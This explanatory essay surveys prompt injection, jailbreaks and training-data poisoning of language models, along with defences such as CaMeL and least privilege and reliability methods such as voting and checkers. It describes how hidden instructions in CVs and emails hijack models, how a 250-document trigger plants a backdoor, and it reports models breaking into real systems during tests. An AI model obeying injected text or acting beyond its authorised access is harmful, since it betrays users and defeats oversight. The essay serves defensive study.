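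An attacker who learns from failed attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tried to talk 15 commercial models into breaking their rules. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a success rate in the low single digits for single requests, but nearly 25 per cent when the attacker could rephrase and escalate over several turns. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer exchanges, so a ranking based on single requests would have overrated some models and underrated others.

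### Instructions and data in one sequence

Suppose that a recruiter's software tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells the reader to approve it. The model computes

P(next token | instructions, CV)

The comma in this formula is only for human readers. The network receives a single sequence of tokens, which includes the hidden line. Chat software puts markers between the parts of a prompt, and developers train models to give text in some parts less authority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned from examples how to treat them. This learned behavior can fail on unfamiliar inputs, just as refusals can.

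Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's name straight into a command, a visitor can type a "name" that ends the command and starts another. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately, so the database never executes the name as a command, whatever it contains. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

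Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, because for them "there is only ever 'next token'". David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. OpenAI admitted something similar in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

This argument from next-token prediction shows only that there is no guarantee attacks will fail. They needn't succeed often, because a network can learn to treat instructions and data differently, and current models mostly do. But an engineer can't inspect what the network has learned and conclude that no input will get past it, as they can with a parameterised query.

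David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges tricks it into acting on their behalf. The designer should assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and make sure the result would be tolerable.

### How often attacks succeed

Some of the best data on how often attacks succeed comes from a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, most of them from 2025 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker writes part of a marketing email to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as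 a success only if the assistant's final answer also gave no sign of the attack.

About 3 per cent of the contestants' attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of ideas. They could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack, but each attack had only one turn to work.

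Newer models do better. Anthropic published a comparison on another Gray Swan test, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives these figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
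| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says it roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. Refusing harmful requests is a separate skill, however. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

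As a browser agent with extra safeguards, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. Without the safeguards, 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. Attacks could still succeed at a low rate with the safeguards in place, because even if they worked in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 129 would find none about one time in 20. The result also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding tool that found no successful attacks, after which an independent researcher succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of tries. Adaptive testing, in which attackers design their attempts around a particular defence, has broken many published defences.

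Companies are also hard to compare. In spring 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 covered four uses and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one use, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act much earlier, by publishing text that developers will later collect for training. To measure how much text this takes, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

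Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest models' 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would have been 260 million tokens for these models.

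Next-token training may explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives the model no examples of what should follow the trigger. The model can learn the planted behaviour without doing worse on ordinary text, and a test that lacks the trigger won't reveal it. However, in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

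The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference.

The experiment makes it unsafe to assume that a huge training set dilutes poisoned documents, and it gives engineers another reason not to rely on the model's own judgement. It doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something more useful to an attacker in a leading model, because gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious threat and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards.

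### Limits outside the model

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. OpenAI had reported a similar incident at Hugging Face shortly before. Even a developer's own test agents therefore need limits that the model can't override. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whether the model is mistaken, poisoned or under attack.

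The simplest design is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need a tool for sending it, and without that tool an injected instruction to forward the inbox does nothing. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails you can't read your files, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either.

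Permissions are too crude when the task requires dangerous tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it put confidential data in a plausible message. A list of allowed tools doesn't distinguish this message from a legitimate one.

A person can approve each consequential action instead. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think this would prevent many attacks on an email assistant if the user is vigilant. A draft is easy to check on a desktop screen but much harder to check through a voice interface. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. Willison worries more that people who have to approve everything will tire and start to approve without looking, so approval works best when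 the software rarely asks for it.

Logs help against persistent attackers, who usually have to refine an attack before it works. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because a series of failed calls may reveal an attack early.

Other defences restrict how untrusted text can affect the agent's actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees the untrusted text or the quarantined model's output. It refers to that output by labels, such as "email summary 1".

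This stops instructions in an email from controlling the privileged model, which has the tools. But the email can still influence what the quarantined model returns, and the privileged model may then use that output in a tool call.

### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the system to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and separate software, called the interpreter, runs it one step at a time.

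Suppose that an attacker wrote the last email and hid an instruction in it to give his own address as Bob's.

| Step | Who or what performs it | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Planning model, which sees only the user's request | Nothing |
| Fetch the last email | Interpreter | The text of the email |
| Extract Bob's address | Reading model, which has no tools | The address |
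| Check the recipient | Interpreter | Nothing |
| Send the reminder | Interpreter | Nothing, if the check fails |

The attack succeeds at the third step because the reading model's output is only required to have the format of an email address, which the attacker's address satisfies. With two separate models and no further check, the assistant would send the reminder to the attacker.

CaMeL tags every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Any value computed from it inherits these tags. The address came from the email, so it carries the email's untrusted tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy to decide whether to allow the call. Here the policy permits messages only to trusted recipients, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user to approve the address.

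If the policies and tags are correct, an email can't add a step to the program or send data to a recipient whom the policy forbids, even if it completely deceives the model that reads it. This guarantee holds for every attempt, not just most of them, so an attacker who tries 500 times is no better off than one who tries once. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the policies can block some unsafe actions even if the plan itself is corrupted. They could therefore also limit the damage from a poisoned planning model.

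The guarantee doesn't make the data true, so if the attacker's email gave the address of another trusted colleague, the reminder could go to the wrong person. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studied attacks that supply false data rather than instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time against agents based on GPT-5.2 without additional defences, and 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL with normal policies. The rate fell to zero when CaMeL also tracked indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which branch of a program runs. Writing complete policies for real systems would be much harder than writing them for this test.

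A user can also remove the protection that comes from separating the planner from the reader by asking the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on such a task with the policies switched off. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, which allowed an injection to succeed.

### What the guarantee costs

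With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in those reruns, but the number of tasks it completed fell so far that *The LLMbda Calculus* calls the result a "utility collapse". The paper claims that a newer design, Randori, achieves almost perfect security without this loss. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models. The share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from 26 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the combination of defence and model.

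Much of CaMeL's disadvantage comes from planning before reading tool output. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code to process the output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the tool descriptions in two standard tests omitted the format, and that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to work reasonably well. Developers can write those descriptions once for each set of tools, so this part of the disadvantage is modest.

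Tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads are harder to support. When someone asks an assistant to deal with whatever the builder's email requires, the email determines the plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most could not support such tasks and that 33 of the 41 required extra computation.

That computation can be large for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL raised input tokens from 1.8 million to 2.95 million and output tokens from about 13,000 to 456,000. The planner had to write long programs that covered every screen the agent might encounter.

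CaMeL checks policies only when the program calls a tool, so the program may do a lot of work before reaching a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and tests them against rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and can write a new program. Rules can also require future actions, such as eventually closing every incident ticket. The software treats loops as if they could run any number of times, a cautious assumption that sometimes makes it reject a safe program.

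### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several designs that trade some flexibility for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
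| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause mistakes about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values, within the limits of any policies |
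| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step but not the answer |

The last pattern protects against malicious requests rather than malicious documents. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the request, so the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

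The best pattern depends on the task. For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning in advance to make the assistant only slightly less useful, because its actions rarely need to depend on what an email says. For example, to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to run a search and then send messages, whoever the collaborators are. But a fixed plan doesn't protect the content of those messages. If the user asks the assistant to reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up confidential information and include it in the reply.

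A fixed plan is weaker protection for an assistant that organises files. The plan may need only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, but an attacker could use the same commands to move sensitive files to a public folder. Map-reduce is safer if the task can be divided up. To collect tax documents, for example, one model can look at each file and answer only whether it concerns tax. An attacker who plants a malicious file can then only cause that file to be put in the wrong folder. An action selector would be safer still, but someone would have to write every command in advance, and the assistant would lose most of its ability to interpret vague requests.

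Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their patterns work by removing an agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks, which many people want agents to have.

### The case for training models to resist

Training a model to ignore injected instructions avoids most of these drawbacks. The user doesn't have to write policies and has fewer actions to approve, and the agent can still decide what to do after it has read something. If training made successful attacks rare enough, the restrictions might not be worth the tasks they prevent.

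OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, trained by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defending models. It was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. In a recreation of Dziemian and colleagues' contest, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. It also took control of a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

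OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. In several tests of indirect injection, where the malicious text is in material such as a web page, it resisted more than 97 per cent of attacks. One type of attack that had worked over 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect the model's general abilities and that the model didn't achieve these results by refusing legitimate requests.

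These gains are large, but the 0.05 per cent figure comes from the attacker that supplied the model's training examples. The tests used new scenarios, which makes the result more convincing. However, KataGo learned to stop the attackers it had practised against and then lost to newly trained ones. In Anthropic's comparison, other attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20 per cent of the time. That figure comes from a competitor of OpenAI. It also measures indirect injection, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure for direct attacks.

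Indirect attacks matter more for agents, and models still fail against them too often to be the only defence. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. At a failure rate of 2.87 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 24 independent attempts. More training data may not lower that rate. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated.

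Engineers can combine training with limits outside the model. On Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 8.0 per cent against the model alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. A model that resists most attacks also triggers fewer false alarms and approval requests, so people are more likely to read the ones that remain. For an assistant that drafts replies for its user to send, a well-trained model and a quick check may be enough. An agent that can pay invoices needs a rule in ordinary software about who may receive money. David C advises that a task may not be a good use for a language model if it needs more freedom than such rules allow and its owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

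## Reliability engineering for models that sometimes fail easy tasks

Limiting an agent's actions reduces the damage a wrong answer can do, but it doesn't make the answer right. An engineer who needs right answers has to measure how often the model gives them, then add ways to outvote, catch or hand off the wrong ones.

### Measuring success on every attempt

If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

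pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With p at 98 per cent, at least one of 16 attempts is practically certain to succeed, but all 16 succeed only 72 per cent of the time. On a test with many tasks, p differs from task to task, so pass^k has to be worked out for each task and then averaged. Two agents with the same ordinary accuracy can then get very different results:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
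|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 90 tasks out of 100, never the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves each of the 100 tasks 90% of the time | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

An agent that always fails the same ten tasks is easier to build on than one that can fail on any task, including one it solved yesterday. An engineer can find the ten tasks and give them to someone else.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of easy questions that uses this kind of scoring. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 questions, one of which asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI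 the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in all. Kelly and colleagues call this score family pass^4.

The researchers sampled each question six times. A common way to estimate pass^4 from six attempts is to take every possible set of four and calculate the fraction with no mistakes. If one of the six attempts was wrong, only five of the 15 sets are free of mistakes, so the question scores 33 per cent even though the model answered it correctly five times out of six.

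OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models. It answered 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt and scored 92.4 per cent on family pass^4. The top five models all reached 100 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough, but they averaged 85.8 per cent on family pass^4. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7 per cent and the weakest model 18.6 per cent.

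If Astra had answered each question correctly with an independent 97.8 per cent chance, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 70 per cent of families. The actual share was much higher, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few families. It could solve even those some of the time, so it didn't simply lack the ability.

With 136 families, a score of 92.4 per cent has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so small differences between the leaders mean little. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the confidence intervals come from resampling whole families. This is the right choice because a model that fails one variant is likely to fail the others, so treating the 544 questions as independent would make the scores look more precise than they are.

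#### What the exam leaves open

The scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that each model fails just 2 per cent of the time would have a 33 per cent chance of being kept, because the five models make 20 attempts in total. The exam therefore mixes questions that models are known to struggle with and some that they answer correctly nearly as often as people do.

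People also make mistakes on it. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly, and that raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. Astra's comparable figure is 97.8 per cent, not 92.4. People would presumably get some of the same questions wrong each time, so their strict score can't be calculated from the 90.8 per cent average.

The exam is weak evidence about next-token prediction because most of the failures were visual. Kelly and colleagues classed 73 per cent of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. According to Rojas, 316 of the questions include a picture and 228 are text only. Even if all the other errors came from text questions, the questions with pictures would have produced about twice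 as many errors per question. A model that receives a blurred or incomplete description of a picture can miscount the objects in it however the model was trained to produce text.

More reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which fits the idea that the error happens before the reasoning starts. The models had no web search or code tools, so the text scores may understate how well a system with those tools would do on tasks such as manipulating symbols by rule. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

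### Agents over repeated runs

Agents use tools and hold long exchanges, which gives them more ways to vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One of their two tests, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the rest.

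They measure the consistency of outcomes by taking the share p of runs that succeed on each task and averaging

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The score is slightly generous with so few runs. An agent that succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin should score zero, but with five runs it would average 0.2.

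No model was very consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. For many models, rewording the instructions did more harm than making tools fail.

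The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The choice of weights is open to dispute, but the slow progress on consistency doesn't depend on it. The study also used only one set of agent software per benchmark, so better software might have made the same models more consistent.

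Rabanser and colleagues calculate the severity of failures separately from the overall score. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average harm when it does, and they treat any worsening as a reason not to deploy the agent. If an agent behaves well 99 times and then empties a customer's account, averaging all the runs together would hide the failure. On τ-bench, newer models broke rules much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

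#### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Regulators in aviation aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No one could demonstrate that figure just by testing. If n independent trials produce no failures, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that a system meets the aviation target would take three billion hours without one. Each trial also has to resemble real use, and a new version of the model may require a new set of trials. Engineers avoid such long trials by combining parts they can test, so that a disaster requires several to fail together.

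### Voting

The simplest combination is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If three attempts are independent and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

This cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent but takes three times as much computing. The software must detect whether two answers agree, which is easy for dates and totals but hard for essays.

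Voting favours the most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the right answer has a 40 per cent chance and one wrong answer has a 60 per cent chance, the majority of three attempts is right only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. The question about Alice's brother had this problem, since the models' most common answer to its hard versions was wrong.

#### A million steps without an error

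*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that reasoning models had failed as the number of disks grew. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that is 99 per cent accurate per move would have almost no chance of finishing alone. The paper's system, MAKER, divides the work into tiny subtasks and collects answers to each until one answer leads by k votes.

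A short argument shows why a small lead is enough. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones than the original, so its probability is smaller by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This holds for every sequence, and therefore

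P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

For an accuracy of 99 per cent, p/(1 − p) is 99. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead, k | Wrong decisions | Million-move runs with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically all |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically all |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 66% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 1.1% |
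| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that all the wrong votes agree. If they were split among several answers, a wrong answer would be even less likely to win.

The extra computation is modest. When k is 4, each decision takes about 4.1 votes on average, or 4.3 million answers for the whole puzzle. Since the error rate falls exponentially with k, a task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more vote. A long task is therefore feasible even if the model makes a mistake on one step in 100, unlike in LeCun's formula, because the system corrects each mistake before the next step.

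The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Its moves are small and the position after each one is easy to describe, so each subtask can include all the information needed to complete it. The paper also acknowledges that one could write code to solve the puzzle, as Lawsen had pointed out. The result shows that language models can execute a very long procedure reliably when someone has found a way to divide it, but not that they can find the division themselves for a task such as a legal investigation, where the next step depends on what the last one revealed.

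### Shared errors

Both calculations assume independent mistakes, and they fail badly without that assumption. Imagine that a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but that half of these errors come from questions it always gets wrong. Its other errors are random. Voting then helps only with the random half:

| Number of votes | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
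| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 95.0% |

In the million-move puzzle, one bad position could ruin the run. If the model produced a particular wrong move there 60 per cent of the time and the correct move 40 per cent, voting until one move led by four votes would select the wrong move 84 per cent of the time. A model's average accuracy per step doesn't show whether such a position exists.

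Repeated answers from one model can be strongly correlated. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, gave Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. With one attempt at each question, it got 43 wrong. If every attempt at every question had an independent 22 per cent chance of error, a majority vote over 15 attempts would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The vote actually failed on 20 of 196 questions, or 10 per cent. It corrected about half of the errors, and on most of the remaining questions the model kept returning to a wrong answer.

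Votes from different models should share fewer errors than votes from a single model, but their errors are still not independent. Models from several companies failed both example questions that Kelly and colleagues print, though the researchers chose those questions to illustrate failures. The ring attack that defeated KataGo also worked on other Go programs. Models trained on much of the same web text may also learn similar shortcuts and assign similar probabilities to text.

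An engineer can measure how often two models fail on the same questions before paying for the second. If each model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 1 per cent. If both are wrong on 6 per cent, the second model adds little. The most harmful cases are when both give the same wrong answer, because comparing their answers won't reveal the error. Voting over several wordings of a question may help when the errors come from one wording, but not when the model misreads a picture that every version depends on.

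### Checking an answer by other means

A checker that works differently from the model is less likely to repeat its mistakes. It is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. In such cases, an engineer can build a reliable system from an unreliable model with a high pass@k by letting it try many times and keeping an answer that passes the check.

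How far the engineer can trust an accepted answer depends on both the model and the checker. If the model is right with probability p, and the checker passes a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, then

P(right | passed) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

| Model right, p | Right answers passed, a | Wrong answers passed, b | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
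| 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 50% |

In the last row, the model produces 99 wrong answers for each right one, so a checker that misses only one wrong answer in 100 still accepts about as many wrong answers as right ones. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Hard tasks therefore need much better checkers than easy ones.

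Mathematical proofs have the best checkers. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can confirm that each step follows from the last, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a model produced it after 1,000 failed attempts. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress, made with AI assistance, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. But the program checks the proof only against the formal statement, so if someone translated the question into Lean incorrectly, it will accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

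Software tests give limited assurance because they cover only chosen cases. A function that should sort a list might pass ten tests and still lose repeated items, if none of the ten lists had any. Engineers can instead test properties of the output, such as whether it is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. These two properties fully define a correct sort, and a program can check them on thousands of random lists. But if a language model writes both the function and its tests, the same misunderstanding may appear in both.

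Code can also replace the model for part of a task. A program that adds up an invoice will get the total right every time if the model copied the figures correctly. A separate check can compare the copied figures with the original document.

Many tasks offer no such shortcut. The easiest way to check the number of mugs without steam is to count them again, which requires the skill that failed. A program can confirm that every quotation in a contract summary appears in the contract, but not that the summary includes everything important. Checking only an answer's format is weak evidence that the answer is right, just as legal moves were poor evidence that a taxi model had a good map.

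### Warning signals at run time

When answers are hard to check, an engineer can look for signs that a particular answer is likely wrong and send only those cases for further work. Asking the model how confident it is takes very little extra compute. Rabanser and colleagues asked after each task and judged the replies by their calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful task received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one.

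An agent that is right on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is no better than chance because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. An agent can therefore learn to state its average accuracy more precisely without learning to recognise its failures. In the tests, calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones.

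#### Uncertainty in the tokens

A model's token probabilities offer another signal. A model that gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 is less certain than one that gives them 0.98 and 0.01. Thoria and colleagues calculated five measures from these probabilities along the chain of thought, such as the gap between the top two tokens, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the final answer would be wrong. They used 23 combinations of model and test material, with models ranging from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

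In 14 combinations, uncertainty near the start of the chain predicted failure better than uncertainty over the whole chain. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had committed to a wrong approach early. In the other nine, the whole chain was more informative, which they attribute to doubt that persisted to the end. The distinction matters for voting because if a model usually settles on the same wrong approach, the wrong answer will win the vote.

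Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 cases, but this is weaker evidence for two separate kinds of failure than it seems. They counted a combination as early commitment only if an early part of the chain beat the whole, which is also what they predicted for early commitment, so all 14 of those cases were bound to fit. The early part's advantage was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

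The comparison with voting is more useful to an engineer. It uses PR-AUC, which is higher when a signal flags many of the wrong answers with few false alarms. A perfect signal scores 1, and a useless one scores about the failure rate. On GPQA Diamond, token uncertainty from one answer scored about 0.42, while agreement among 15 answers scored about 0.78. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045 in the three models tested, but with 198 questions, gains of this size could be due to chance.

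Agreement was therefore the better signal even for Gemma, which Thoria and colleagues had classed as committing early on this test. However, measuring token uncertainty takes much less computation and can help identify when voting is unnecessary. The researchers could skip voting on the 30 per cent of questions where Gemma was most certain and still catch almost all the cases in which voting would have failed. There were only 20 such cases, so the result is promising but not dependable. Access to token probabilities is also limited. They were available for only the top 20 tokens from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were not available from Anthropic's Claude models.

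#### Unfamiliar input inside the network

A model can be confidently wrong on an unusual input, as Bhatia's puzzle solver was, so checking its uncertainty won't catch every error. Another approach is to try to detect unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses sparse autoencoders to examine which internal features activate when text departs from the training data. Unfamiliar text, including text with small typos and prompts designed to defeat safety training, made language models activate more features unrelated to the text. Software could measure this before the model starts its answer.

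The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so for most commercial models only the developer could use it. It also measures unfamiliarity, not error. Models answer plenty of misspelt questions correctly, and they get familiar questions wrong when they have learned a popular misconception. The paper uses the measure to guide further training that makes models more robust, which may be more practical than using it as an alarm.

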